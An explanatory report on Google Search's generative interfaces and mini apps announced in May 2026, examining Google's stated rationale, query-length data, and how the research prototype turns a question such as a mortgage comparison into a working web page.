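# Generated interfaces, mini apps and agentic coding in Google Search

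## What Google announced in May 2026

Google Search can answer some questions by writing a small computer program and running it on the results page. Someone who asked how a mechanical watch works used to get a list of links, and in recent years perhaps a written summary above them. Now the answer can be an interactive simulation, such as a drawing of the watch's mechanism with a control that winds the spring and sets the gears turning. An AI model writes the program after the question arrives.

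The watch example comes from Google, which used it on 19 May 2026 when it announced two features at Google I/O, its annual developer conference. The first is generative user interface (UI), in which the AI model writes an answer's interface (layout, controls, graphics) as well as its content. The second is the mini app, Google's name for a tracker or dashboard that Search codes for one user's ongoing task and that the user can return to. Generative UI had been in Search in a limited form since November 2025. Mini apps were new, and in May Google had only promised them.

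### The results page and its AI answers

For many years, Google's search results page consisted mainly of advertisements and links to websites. Google has since added two kinds of AI-written answers.

An AI Overview is an AI-written answer that appears automatically above the links on some ordinary results pages. According to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, one appears when Google's systems determine that AI would be especially helpful, for example when someone wants a quick understanding drawn from several sources. Users cannot turn the feature off, but they can apply a "Web" filter after searching to see only text links.

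AI Mode is the conversational part of Google Search, where users ask long questions and follow-ups. It uses a technique Google calls "query fan-out", which divides a question into subtopics, searches for all of them at the same time and combines the results into one answer with links. Google first offered AI Mode in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online marketing. Google opened it to all adult users in the US that May and to most of the world by October.

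Someone who has read an AI Overview can now type a follow-up question beneath it and continue in AI Mode without repeating the first question. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than 1 billion. The larger number includes everyone whose search brought up an overview, so it measures reach better than demand. Still, it suggests how much the audience for a new kind of answer depends on where in Search it appears.

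### From written answers to working controls

Both kinds of answer come from a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and generates new text piece by piece. It usually produces a Markdown answer, which is text with headings, lists and tables but no working controls. Code is also text, so a model that has learned from enough of it can write programs.

Web pages combine three kinds of code: HTML for structure, CSS for appearance and JavaScript for behaviour. For the watch, the HTML would place a drawing, a slider and a caption on the page, and the CSS would set their colours, sizes and positions. The JavaScript would recalculate the angle of every gear each time the user moved the slider. A model that writes all three produces a working page that runs in an ordinary web browser without any installation.

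*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google Research prototype in which the model sends HTML, CSS and JavaScript to the user's browser. The paper defines generative UI as the creation of "not only content but an entire user experience". Google added generative UI to AI Mode on 18 November 2025, the day the paper was published. Only US subscribers to its paid AI Pro and AI Ultra plans could use it, and they had to select "Thinking" from a menu of models. One demonstration answered a request to show how the enzyme RNA polymerase copies DNA into RNA, and how the process differs between bacterial cells and cells like our own. The research prototype and the product in Search are related but not identical, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

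In agentic coding, an AI model plans, writes and revises code, using tools, with little step-by-step human direction. Google (2025) introduced Antigravity, its platform for agentic coding, in November 2025 for software developers, who give it a task and check on its progress. In the company's example, an agent (a model that acts through tools) writes the code for a new feature, launches the application from a command line, then opens a browser to check that the feature works.

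By May 2026, Antigravity had reached version 2.0, a desktop application from which a developer could run several agents in parallel. It ran on what Google calls the agent harness, the software around the model that lets it use tools and keeps track of its tasks. Google told developers in *Building the agentic future* (2026) that they could now build on the same harness that powers its own products.

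That harness is probably what Google means by bringing Antigravity into Search, since a person who asks about a watch never sees a code editor or a command line. Google did not specify in its May posts how much of the planning, writing and testing cycle Search would go through for a single question, which matters because each round of checking makes the user wait longer.

### The calculator and other fixed widgets

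Google has offered interactive tools on its results page since at least 2009. *Improve Your Search Experience*, a Google help page that the University of North Texas archived in May of that year, told users to type a calculation or unit conversion into the search box to get an answer from the built-in calculator. The tools have since expanded. *Gestionar la calculadora, el convertidor d'unitats i els codis de color*, the Catalan edition of a more recent Google help page, lists working out restaurant tips, solving geometry problems and graphing functions as uses for the calculator.

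Engineers made that calculator once for a whole class of queries. Anyone who types a sum gets the same interface, which Google can test thoroughly before it goes live. Building a widget this way only makes economic sense for common needs, such as converting miles to kilometres, which millions of people want to do. No company would assign a team to build one that shows what happens to a particular type of watch escapement when the spring runs down, because very few people want to see that.

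Generative UI changes that calculation by making the interface on request. Leviathan and colleagues contrast it with the "static, predefined interfaces" in which AI models normally present their answers, and they look forward to a time when users no longer have to choose from an existing catalogue of applications. The drawback is that no engineer has tested that particular watch before it reaches the user, though one may have tested the system that wrote it. Google could find a wrong gear ratio in a fixed widget and correct it once for everybody, but errors in generated interfaces can differ from one answer to the next.

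The old calculator is plainly the better tool for working out a fifteen per cent tip. The case for generated interfaces depends on questions that no existing widget covers, and Google chose examples of that kind.

### The terms of the announcement

Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, set out both features in Google's *A new era for AI Search*. They were to run on Antigravity and on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model that Google released the same day and made the default in AI Mode worldwide. Pichai described the model as four times faster than other leading models in the rate at which it produces text. Speed has an obvious use here, since a page of code is far longer than a typical written answer. But that is a figure for the model in general, and PPC Land pointed out that Google's Search announcement came with no comparison of response times. (The model has since been overtaken: by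 late November 2026 Google was advertising two newer ones in Search, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Carbon.)

For single questions, Search would design a layout and assemble it in real time from components such as interactive visuals, tables, graphs and simulations. Besides the watch, Reid's post mentions astrophysics. The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported a more specific example from Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search: an explanation of how a black hole affects spacetime. Stein told Eadicicco (*AI is changing the internet forever. Here's how*) that the reason for the whole effort was that people now ask harder questions, which have no clear answer on the web.

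Google promised generative UI to everyone in Search that summer, free of charge. Set beside the release of November 2025, the main change was who could have it, since the earlier version had required a subscription and an American account. "Everyone" was left fairly loose. The company listed no countries or languages for generative UI, and it did not say whether the feature would stay in AI Mode or also appear in AI Overviews, where people would meet it without having gone looking for it. (It did both in the end, starting in August, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* (2026) recounts.)

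Mini apps are for subjects that someone returns to over weeks or months. Google's examples were planning a wedding and managing a home move. Pichai called the dashboards and trackers "persistent", and unlike with generative UI, a user can come back to a mini app and make progress on it. In the most detailed example, a user who wants to start a new health routine asks for a fitness tracker, and Search codes it, drawing on reviews, live maps and local data such as the weather. Such a tracker might suggest a run on a dry evening and a nearby gym on a wet one, though Google did not go into that much detail.

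Google said mini apps would arrive "in the coming months", starting with AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the US. AI Ultra cost at least $100 a month at the time. "Starting" suggests other users would follow, but Google gave no date for them and did not say whether they would have to pay.

| | Generative UI | Mini apps |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain or explore one question | Keep track of an ongoing task |
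| Lifetime | One answer, made on the spot | Persistent; the user can return to it |
| Data used | No specific sources named in the announcement | Reviews, live maps and local data such as weather (fitness tracker example) |
| Promised audience | Everyone in Search, free of charge | First, AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the US |
| Promised date | Summer 2026 | "In the coming months" |

The row on data is incomplete. Google already has weather and map data, but a fitness tracker is of little use unless it also stores the user's past activity. Google did not explain in the announcement where Search would keep such entries, how long a mini app would last, or what would happen to a user's records if Search rewrote the code. These questions apply to any application that stores personal information, but they hardly arise for a watch simulation, which the user can close without saving anything.

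Google repeated the same basic terms that week in Pichai's keynote, in *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (Google, 2026) and, more briefly, in *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (Google, 2026). The repetition makes clear what Google had committed to, but it isn't evidence that either feature worked well. In the same keynote, Google also announced a redesigned search box, "information agents" that monitor the web on a user's behalf, and more help with bookings. *Google Shifts to AI Search* (Schneid, 2026) reported that the redesign was the company's biggest change to the search box in more than 25 years.

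Press reports quickly blurred the distinction between the two features. SiliconANGLE's *Google reimagines search with AI agents and generative interfaces* (2026) also uses "mini app" for one-off visuals, such as a model of the solar system, and changes the date for subscribers to the summer. Search Engine Land's *Google lets you build your own app within Google Search* opens in the present tense, as if people could already build their own apps, and gives the correct terms only further down. Google's own *The latest AI news we announced in May 2026* (2026) still uses the future tense, saying that "you'll be able to" ask Search for a fitness tracker.

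## Google's reason: questions with no ready answer online

Google's case for generated interfaces rests on the change that Stein described. Stein told Eadicicco of CNN in the week of I/O that the "much longer and harder questions" people now ask "no longer have a clear response anywhere on the internet". Stein presumably meant that the questions have become too long and hard for existing pages to answer clearly, not that answers have disappeared from the web. Search therefore pieces an answer together from several sources.

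Reid gave a milder account to NPR, the US public radio network. In WNYC's *Ask AI or just Google it?*, Reid described users moving from keywords to longer, natural-language questions: "They're asking the question that they really have." Reid also said people want a mix of AI and the web, which doesn't quite fit the idea that the web has no answer for them.

Stein's explanation combines three claims: that searches have become longer, that many of them can't be answered by any single page, and that a working program answers them better than text does. Any of these could be true without the others. A good page may already exist for a forty-word question, while a search as short as "black hole simulator" clearly calls for a program.

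### How much longer searches have become

Google's main figure is that the average AI Mode query is three times as long as a traditional search. Google published the figure in *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.* on the day of the announcement. The document also reports that AI Mode queries have more than doubled every quarter since launch, which means at least a sixteenfold rise over a full year. Part of that rise reflects wider access, because Google was opening AI Mode to more people during that year.

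Google does not give the average lengths, in words or characters, or explain how it measures the more than one in six AI Mode queries that arrive as voice, images or video. All of the data are internal, and Google keeps AI Mode out of its public Google Trends site, so nobody else can recompute the figures. *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, 2026), Google's own summary, loosely describes the one-in-six figure as a share of "searches in the U.S.", without mentioning AI Mode.

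Semrush, a company that sells search marketing data, analysed almost 69 million Google sessions on US desktop computers between 1 May and 5 July 2025 (Yudina and Drozdov, 2025, *Google AI Mode's Early Adoption and SEO Impact*). AI Mode queries averaged 7.22 words and traditional ones 4.0, a ratio of about 1.8. Google's ratio would put the AI Mode average nearer twelve words. Both ratios may be right, since Google's figure came almost a year later and isn't limited to desktop computers.

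Neither ratio shows that anyone's questions have become longer. If people take their long questions to AI Mode and leave the short ones in the ordinary search box, the gap between the two averages will grow without any change in what people want to know. Length also depends on what people expect the tool to handle. In an earlier Semrush study that Yudina and Drozdov cite, ChatGPT users' prompts averaged about 23 words, but only about four when they had switched on the chatbot's search feature.

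A better measure is how Google searches as a whole have changed over time. Semrush told Eadicicco that searches of 11 or more words had risen from 3.27% to 5.37% of the total, and conversational ones from 5% to 20%. The median search still had three words. If both sets of figures cover the same searches, about 73% or more of the conversational ones had ten words or fewer.

Eadicicco gives no dates or sample for those percentages. The article cites a Semrush analysis of 1 billion lines of US clickstream data (records of the pages people visit), but only for a figure on traffic from ChatGPT. That analysis covered October 2024 to February 2026, according to Search Engine Land. The increase in long searches may come from the same data or from another study, and without a start date, readers can't tell how fast it happened.

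Other measurements mostly suggest that searches are getting longer, but only modestly. PPC Land reported that Datos, a data company owned by Semrush, found the fastest relative growth in US searches of six to nine words. RealityMine's *AI-powered search* puts the average US Google search at 26 characters, up from 24 a year earlier. That increase is less than half a word, though searches of more than 30 characters gained share more quickly.

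Website owners and advertisers have had trouble finding even that much. Adido, a marketing agency, looked at 25 travel sites in Search Console, the Google tool that shows site owners which searches brought up their pages. It found no major shift, and phrases of two or three words still dominated. Kerhoas (2026), in *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports*, found no clear move towards longer queries in more than 400 advertising accounts. These findings are weak grounds for doubting Google, however. Kerhoas also found gaps in the advertising reports, and Search Console leaves out very rare queries to protect privacy, so it may miss many long questions, which are nearly always rare.

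Search Console can also mislead in the other direction. *The AI Conversations Leaking Into Your Search Console* (Mohanadasan, 2026) traces some of the chat-like queries there to AI agents and to bots that marketers use to track their visibility. Many of the queries that do look like human conversation are very short. GSC Wizard's *AI Mode Queries in Search Console* covers 155 sites from June 2025 to September 2026 and reports a 39-fold rise in follow-up questions such as "what about salary". A person can explore a complicated subject through a dozen short queries like that, which wouldn't be visible in the average query length.

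On balance, people write longer queries in AI Mode, and ordinary searches seem to be lengthening slowly. It is less clear how much of Search the AI Mode figures describe, since longer queries could be common among AI Mode users but rare across all searches. AI Mode has a billion monthly users, yet it accounted for only 0.16% of US desktop visits in March 2026, according to Datos figures in PPC Land. The two numbers don't contradict each other, because those visits include every kind of website and leave out phones.

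Google has also helped cause the change that Stein describes. Reid told Bloomberg that AI Overviews had produced "meaningfully longer queries", according to WrittenlyHub's *Search Isn't Keyword-First Anymore, Says Google Search VP*. The redesigned search box expands as people type and suggests ways to word a question, which will presumably make queries longer still. Robert Langenback, who runs a search marketing agency, told Eadicicco that searches were getting longer before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and have lengthened much faster since, because AI has "almost trained people how to search differently". But RealityMine found the same lengthening among people who don't use ChatGPT. Stein's account, in which harder questions came first and Google responded, is incomplete at best.

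### Whether the web already has the answer

A long question isn't necessarily a hard one. The nearest thing to evidence of missing answers also comes from Semrush, which compared ChatGPT prompts with its database of search keywords. For most of the study period, it found no match for 65% to 85% of the prompts, MediaPost reported. In one example, the manager of a 12-person remote engineering team that keeps missing deadlines asks what to change about the weekly stand-up meetings.

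Probably nobody had searched for those exact words before, but a keyword database lists the phrases people type, not what websites contain. A decent article on stand-up meetings for remote teams might serve that manager well. The prompts also came from ChatGPT users, who may ask Google different questions.

The same objection applies to Google's own statistic on new queries. About 15% of each day's searches were ones Google had never received before, a share that had held steady since 2013, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022). In 2007 it was 25%. Someone who types "watch stops overnight but runs fine when i wear it" may well be the first person to use those words, though repair sites have explained the fault many times.

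Google's report on AI Mode gives a better idea of what people want to know, and much of it is familiar. The top subjects for in-depth explanations include verb conjugation, leaky taps, printer problems and historical events. One sample prompt asks what to do with a 401(k), an American workplace pension, when changing jobs, which financial websites have covered exhaustively. Another asks for a romantic restaurant on Saturday with candlelight, intimate seating and dishes for both pescatarians and vegetarians. It is much harder to imagine one page that answers that. However, the report lists only subjects and hand-picked prompts, and a question about a leaky tap could still be unusual enough to have no ready answer online.

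A proper test would start with a random sample of real queries. Judges would agree on what counts as an adequate answer, then have a fixed time, perhaps ten minutes, to find one page that adequately answers each query. At least two people would need to try each query, because one person's failure might only reflect poor searching. Stein's claim is about a change, so the researchers would also need queries from several years ago and ideally a copy of the web from that time. Google has the queries and could already run most of this test. Neither its report nor Yudina and Drozdov's study contains one.

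### Google's own examples

Some of the examples in Google's announcement fit Stein's reason better than others. The web already has plenty of pages on astrophysics and how a mechanical watch works, some with animations. Banks have offered mortgage calculators for years, and teaching sites have interactive versions of the pH scale, so if Search writes a new version of either, the reason can't be that none existed.

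A fitness tracker for one person's routine is different, because no website has a page that combines tonight's rain forecast, the gyms near their home and their runs from last week. But that was also true in 2010, and people managed with an app or a spreadsheet. Almost any question about someone's private life has no page that answers it, unless they have put the details online.

Planning a wedding falls somewhere in between. Google lists a wedding budget tracker, a monthly household budget and an expense spreadsheet among the most popular financial subjects in Canvas, a tool in AI Mode for organising plans over time. Free templates for all three are easy to find. They don't include the couple's guest list and prices, but the couple would have to give those to a mini app too.

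Google could reasonably reply that a page may exist but not fit the person asking. Suppose a couple wants to know whether to overpay their mortgage for two years and then live on one salary. A standard calculator shows the monthly payment on a loan, and perhaps the effect of a regular overpayment, so they would have to run it several times and combine the results by hand. Google's wording for the watch example was "how your watch works", and a general page might also not cover the user's model.

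Adido's article found little sign of longer queries in the travel data, though its writer admits to using them. The example is a search for a cheap hotel in central York with a bath, breakfast included, close to the station and at no more than £100 a night. Hotels publish all of those facts, but the searcher has to check them against each other, and AI Mode could take over some of that work. Yudina and Drozdov found that AI Mode sessions took two or three searches, about half as many as ordinary sessions, and they interpreted this as a sign of less trial and error. It might also mean that early users brought simpler tasks to AI Mode or gave up sooner.

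The reply is a good one, but it changes the claim from "no page answers this" to "no page answers this exactly as I asked it", which is true of nearly every question once the asker adds enough detail. The useful measure would then be how much work remains after someone has found the best available page. The mortgage question might still take half an hour with a calculator and a notepad, while the pH scale question may need no further work.

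Even when the user still has a lot of work to do, a program isn't always the best way to reduce it. The traveller to York needs a short list of hotels, which a Markdown answer can provide. The couple with the mortgage would gain more from working controls, because they will probably want to change the size of the overpayment and see the effect. The most common keywords in AI Mode searches include "find", "identify" and "summarize", which mostly call for text. Quizzes are a better case for a program, since a quiz that marks the answers needs buttons. They rank second, behind photos, among the things people ask AI Mode to create.

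Google also reports that queries about planning grew 80% faster than AI Mode queries overall in the six months before the announcement. That growth doesn't necessarily reflect demand for mini apps, because the definition of planning includes finding a restaurant as well as making schedules and exercise plans. Usage figures also can't show whether a program would help people more than a written answer. Google's experiments with human raters address that question.

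### Competition from chatbots

If personal questions never had web pages dedicated to answering them, their existence doesn't explain why Google acted in 2026. Models had recently become much better at writing code, which made custom interfaces practical. Google also had a commercial reason to want them. According to Axios' *Google reinvents search before AI rivals replace it*, the company is overhauling its most profitable product because chatbots threaten to replace it. UCLA Anderson Review similarly says that people who had started using chatbots stopped asking Google their questions, so Google made its search box work more like a chatbot to win them back.

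Reid also told WNYC that people who hold a conversation with Search reveal when they have moved from researching a product to buying it, "so we can put better ads". This makes longer questions worth money to Google even if the web already answers them.

Stein's reason could be sincere, and it is surely correct for some questions. But a company competing with chatbots for people's attention would want richer answers on its own results page even where good pages exist elsewhere, whatever the effect on the sites that host them. That motive explains the watch simulation better than a lack of answers online does.

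## How a question becomes a working interface

Google has published very little about the internals of the product in Search, but it has described its research prototype in detail. In their paper, Leviathan and colleagues explain how the prototype's parts work together and print a full set of instructions for the model in an appendix. The prototype is therefore still the best guide to how a model can turn a question into a working page, though its details may not carry over to Search.

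The appendix illustrates an early prototype, so the version that human raters judged may have had somewhat different instructions.

A mortgage comparison is a convenient example to follow through the system because Google uses one itself. *Google Search with Gemini 3* (Reid, 2025) describes an interactive loan calculator that appears in an AI Mode answer and lets the user compare two options to see which saves more in the long term. The technology news site 9to5Google adds that such a calculator might let people change the interest rate and down payment. Suppose someone asks whether to take a 15-year or a 30-year mortgage of $300,000. Google hasn't published its calculator's code, but the prototype's instructions make fairly clear how a model should handle this question.

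### Tools, instructions and repairs

The prototype runs on a general-purpose language model, which was Gemini 3 Pro in the version Leviathan and colleagues described in a blog post alongside the paper. They added a long set of instructions, a server that gives the model access to tools, and small programs that repair its output.

The server offers web search, image search and image generation, among other tools. Search results go back to the model before it writes the page. For pictures, the model instead writes a web address containing a description of the picture, and the user's browser sends that address to the server, which finds or generates the picture. This saves time, but the model writes the page without access to the pictures.

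The instructions also govern where pictures come from. The model should generate pictures of generic subjects and world-famous landmarks, and use image search for named people and for less well-known places and products. It mustn't use the image generator for complex schematics or graphs, which the generator has trouble drawing. On the mortgage page, the model could generate a picture of a house, but it would have to use code to draw a chart of the shrinking debt.

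These rules are part of the system instructions, a text that the model receives before the user's question. The published example has about 3,000 words in five parts: a "core philosophy", sample requests with the expected response, a planning procedure, technical rules, and a few details that the system fills in each time (the date and, if the user has shared it, their location). The technical rules take up most of the text. For instance, a page must adapt to phones as well as large screens and may load almost no code from other sites.

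After the model writes the page, the post-processors add a few things it needs and correct common faults. The appendix lists nine post-processors.

| What the page needs, or what goes wrong | What the post-processor does |
|---|---|
| Services such as Google Maps require an access key | Replaces the model's stand-in text with the real key |
| Errors may occur in the user's browser | Adds code that detects and reports them |
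| JavaScript contains errors from the way the system reads the model's output | Fixes the JavaScript |
| The page lacks some directives for Tailwind, a ready-made collection of styles | Fixes the resulting CSS errors |
| Tailwind styles depend on each other in a circle | Fixes the circular dependencies |
| A quotation mark or similar character could cut off a piece of HTML early | Marks the character so that the browser treats it as text |
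| The model has put citations inside JavaScript code | Removes them |
| The page uses a service such as maps incorrectly | Fixes common mistakes |
| The page refers to icons or other files that don't exist | Fixes common cases |

All nine deal with whether the page works or displays properly. None of them checks a fact against its source or tests whether a calculation is correct. A mortgage page with tidy code but a wrong formula would pass through unchanged.

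### The order of work

The instructions require the model to work through several steps internally before it writes any code. It first interprets the question and the conversation so far, and decides whether it needs to search and what kind of interactive application would suit the user. That choice depends partly on the audience. Leviathan and colleagues note in their blog post that explaining the microbiome to a five-year-old takes different content and features from explaining it to an adult. For the mortgage question, the obvious application is a calculator that shows two loans side by side.

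The model then defines the application's main functions and design, and plans its content. Content planning matters most for stories, whereas a mortgage calculator needs little more than labels and a short explanation. For one sample request, a children's graphic novel about an alien, the model has to write a fixed description of each character and repeat it in every image request, because the image generator has no access to the pictures it made for earlier pages.

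The model then lists the data and images the page will need and plans how to find them. In this example, the list would include current interest rates for both kinds of loan. When the model runs its searches, it often has to follow one with another. If someone says they are travelling to a conference, for instance, it should find out where the conference is and then search for information about that place.

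Once it has the data, the model brainstorms about twelve possible features. For the mortgage, they might include a slider for the interest rate, a chart of the remaining debt, the total interest on each loan, a year-by-year schedule and an estimate of local property tax. The model should then discard any that are weak or unverified, such as the tax estimate if its searches found no reliable figure for the user's area. It should build all the remaining features, which tends to produce rather full pages. Someone who only wanted to compare two monthly payments might get nine or ten features.

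Finally, the model writes one complete HTML page, with its CSS and JavaScript in the same file. It must place the page between two markers so that the system can find the code. According to the instructions, a mistake with the markers will break the application.

These steps are instructions written in ordinary English, and the published design has no mechanism for enforcing them. Leviathan and colleagues don't report how often the model follows the steps in order, or whether it considers a dozen features before choosing. They did test what happens when parts of the instructions are removed.

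The selected examples show how elaborate the finished pages can be. One parent asked for a way to teach a five-year-old arithmetic and binary numbers with cute creatures that play basketball. The system produced an application with four games, including an alien scoreboard where the child flips switches to make binary numbers. A request to explain fractals in depth led to a page with a dimension calculator, several simulations and two linked drawings that change as the user moves the mouse.

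Follow-up questions go through the same process. If the mortgage user asks what would happen with an extra $200 a month, the model should modify the existing application, but it has to write out the whole page again. A calculator with a slider for extra payments would give the answer immediately, so it can make sense to build more features than the user asked for.

### Rules that favour applications over text

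The prototype's main rule is to always build something interactive, even when a sentence could answer the question. If someone asks what time it is, the model should make a clock application, perhaps with clocks for other cities. A search for "ant colony" should produce a simulation with controls for the number of ants and the amount of food. A visitor to Singapore who wants a jogging route of up to 10 kilometres should get a map with one to three routes that start near the hotel and pass some sights.

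Under a related rule, "No walls of text", the model is told to use interactive or visual features wherever possible. Both rules make sense in a research project that tests what a model can build. They would be annoying in a search engine that applied them to every question, since most people who ask the time just want to read it. The mortgage question calls for both controls and text. Controls are good for comparing payments, but the choice also depends on how secure the borrower's job is and what else they could do with the money. Explaining those points takes a few paragraphs, which the model is instructed to avoid.

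The strictest rules concern facts. When a question involves a specific person, place, organisation, brand or event, or requires dates, statistics or current information, the model must search rather than rely on its own knowledge alone. Search results must support every factual claim on the page. Under the instructions, inventing information or failing to search when required is a "critical failure".

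This instruction goes to the same model that writes the page, so it is not a guarantee. The model chooses the searches, selects which results to rely on and assesses whether they support its claims. A second model or a separate program could compare the finished page with the search results, but the paper doesn't describe such a check. Leviathan and colleagues acknowledge in their blog post that the outputs contain occasional inaccuracies.

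The model also mustn't use placeholders, such as dummy text, a button that does nothing, or a chart filled with made-up data to show how it would look. If a feature needs a connection the page doesn't have, the model should remove the feature. For example, a mortgage page shouldn't have an "Apply now" button unless it leads somewhere.

This last rule is worded a little inconsistently. The instructions forbid the model ever to "simulate or illustrate any data", yet they also ask for an ant simulation and allow realistic, self-contained data where outside data don't apply. The intention is probably to ban fake data and allow honest models of how something works, but some cases are hard to classify. If the user hadn't mentioned $300,000, the calculator would still have needed a starting amount, and the instructions don't require the page to label such a figure as an assumption.

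### Working out the mortgage

With a fixed-rate mortgage, the borrower makes the same payment every month. The lender adds a month's interest to the debt and then subtracts the payment. Let P be the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate, n the number of payments and M the monthly payment. After n months, the remaining debt is:

P(1+r)^n − M × ((1+r)^n − 1) / r

The first term is what the loan would have grown to without any payments. The second is what the payments are worth by then, counting the interest that each of them has saved. The loan ends when the debt reaches zero, so setting the whole expression to zero and solving for M gives the standard formula:

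M = P·r(1+r)^n / ((1+r)^n − 1)

At 6% a year, the monthly rate is 0.5%, and a month's interest on $300,000 is $1,500. A 30-year loan has 360 payments. Since 1.005^360 is about 6.0226, each payment is 1,500 × 6.0226 / 5.0226, or about $1,799. A 15-year loan has 180 payments. Since 1.005^180 is about 2.4541, each payment is about $2,532.

The shorter loan therefore costs $733 more a month, but the total interest falls from about $347,500 to $155,700 because the borrower pays down the debt faster. In the first month, both borrowers owe $1,500 in interest, which leaves $299 of the 30-year payment to reduce the debt, compared with $1,032 of the 15-year payment.

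On a page made according to the prototype's instructions, these numbers would have several different origins.

| Part of the page | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The payment formula | The model's knowledge, from its training |
| How often the lender adds interest | The model's knowledge, possibly with a search for local practice |
| The starting interest rates | Web search, because they are current information |
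| The loan amount and the two terms | The user's question at first, then the user's sliders |
| The payments and total interest | The user's browser, which runs the formula |

The last row shows the main advantage of a program over a written answer. Language models can make mistakes when they do arithmetic in text, but here the model only has to write the formula correctly, and the browser does the calculation. If the user moves the rate to 6.5%, the browser immediately recalculates the 30-year payment as $1,896 without sending anything to the model. However, a mistake in the formula will affect the result at every slider position.

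Large mistakes of this kind are easy to spot, but smaller ones could pass unnoticed. If the model failed to divide the annual rate by twelve, the page would show a monthly payment of about $18,000. A subtler error could come from Canadian mortgages, because lenders there generally compound the interest on fixed-rate loans twice a year instead of monthly, which would lower the 30-year payment to about $1,784. A Canadian who got the American version would see a plausible figure that was $14 too high. The model may receive the user's location, but it could use that to choose the right formula only if it had learned the Canadian rule or looked it up.

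Lenders usually charge a lower interest rate on a 15-year loan than on a 30-year one. If the model's searches gave the shorter loan a starting rate of 5.5%, its monthly payment would be about $2,451. A page with a single rate slider for both loans couldn't show the difference in rates, and would make the shorter loan look more expensive than it is.

The formula also fails if the user moves the slider to a rate of zero, because it becomes zero divided by zero. The right answer is the loan divided by the number of payments, or $833 a month over 30 years, but the model has to write that case separately. JavaScript doesn't treat this division as an error. It produces a special value that appears on the screen as "NaN", short for "not a number". The instructions ask the model to include code that catches errors in risky parts of the program, and a post-processor adds code that reports them, but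 neither would necessarily detect this problem.

### Tracing a number to its source

The published instructions don't require the page to show its sources. The model has to find support for its facts, but it doesn't have to put a link, the name of a source or the date of a figure beside a claim. Any links to other sites must open in a new tab, so the designers evidently expected some pages to have links.

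The citation post-processor removes citations that the model has wrongly written inside JavaScript, where they could stop the program from working. Its description doesn't mention citations in the visible text. However, a calculator may well keep its starting values in the JavaScript, so the repair could remove a citation that the model had attached to the 6% rate.

A reader who doubts the $1,799 payment can check it by putting the same loan into another calculator. The 6% rate is harder to check because it could be a national average, one lender's advertised offer or a figure from last month, and the page's source code would probably show only the number 6. The reader would have to ask a follow-up question or search for the current rate. That is a nuisance with a mortgage rate, which many sites publish, but a more serious problem with an obscure statistic.

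Search itself appears to do better than the prototype's instructions require. When generative UI arrived in AI Mode, Reid promised prominent links in all responses. Google's *Watch a podcast discussion about Gemini 3 and the future of Search* introduces an episode in which Stein, as quoted by PPC Land, described links within the AI answer and in a panel on the right. In *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, Budaraju (2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources for both AI Mode and AI Overviews. These improvements are useful, but if a calculator only has a list of links beside it, the reader must still work out which page, if any, supplied the 6%.

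### How long it takes

Leviathan and colleagues report that the prototype often takes a minute or two to produce a page, which they call one of its main limitations. Language models write one token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) at a time. At 100 tokens a second, for example, a page of 10,000 tokens would take 100 seconds to write, and the model also needs time to plan and search.

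Streaming cuts the user's initial wait by about half, though the full page takes just as long to finish. The system sends the page to the browser as the model writes it, so the user can start on the first part before the rest arrives.

A calculator may gain less from streaming than an illustrated article does. The published instructions allow the model to put its JavaScript at the end of the page, and they require code that changes the page to wait until the browser has read the whole page. The mortgage sliders could therefore appear well before they work. However, Leviathan and colleagues write that users can interact with a partly finished page, so their streaming version may handle this differently, or they may mean simpler interactions such as scrolling and reading.

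Another suggested way to speed up generation is speculative decoding, from a 2022 paper by Leviathan and two colleagues. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all together, which takes less time than generating them one by one.

None of this shows how long people wait in Search. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages* (2026) points out that the paper has no timings for the product. Search also uses different models from the prototype. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, who hosted the podcast, said that Gemini 3 Flash was about three times faster in some tests, and Google moved AI Mode to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. Dividing the prototype's two minutes by three would be a guess, because the time saved would depend on which slower model Kilpatrick was comparing Gemini 3 Flash with and how much of the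 wait comes from searching.

Google's designers clearly expected some generated tools, such as calculators, to take longer to appear than an ordinary page of results. Rhiannon Bell, the design lead for Google Search, said on the podcast that they have to "design the latency" so that users know Search is making something for them. She liked the idea of showing the model's thinking steps during the wait.

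### What Google has disclosed about Search

Google describes the connection between the prototype and its products only in general terms. The blog post by Leviathan and colleagues opens by announcing that their implementation has arrived in both the Gemini chatbot app and Search. Later, it describes dynamic view, an experiment in the Gemini app, as "built upon our generative UI implementation", and generative UI experiences as "integrated into" Search. Reid called the paper "foundational" research. The two systems are surely related, and the acknowledgements name several people from the Search team, but Google hasn't said how much of the design the systems share.

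Stein explained on the podcast that Search gives the model a graphing library (ready-made code for drawing graphs), along with styles and advice on when a graph would help. Google's May announcement similarly refers to "assembling components" such as tables, graphs and simulations. The prototype's model has more freedom, since it designs a whole page and can choose a new style each time.

Search is stricter because people who use a search engine many times a day need to know where to look. Stein recalled that the model at first made "a crazy page", and that every page looked different. Bell's team therefore wrote instructions that explain the reasons behind Google's design rules. To decide the size of an element, for example, the model has to consider whether the information is primary or secondary. Leviathan and colleagues solved a similar problem in the prototype by expanding the short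 style section of its instructions. They tried two fixed styles, "Classic" and "Wizard Green", and found that the model adapted even the generated pictures and icons to match.

Ready-made components could also restore some of the reliability of fixed widgets, though not for the mortgage formula, which the model would still have to write. Google hasn't disclosed how much of a typical interactive answer comes from the library and how much the model writes.

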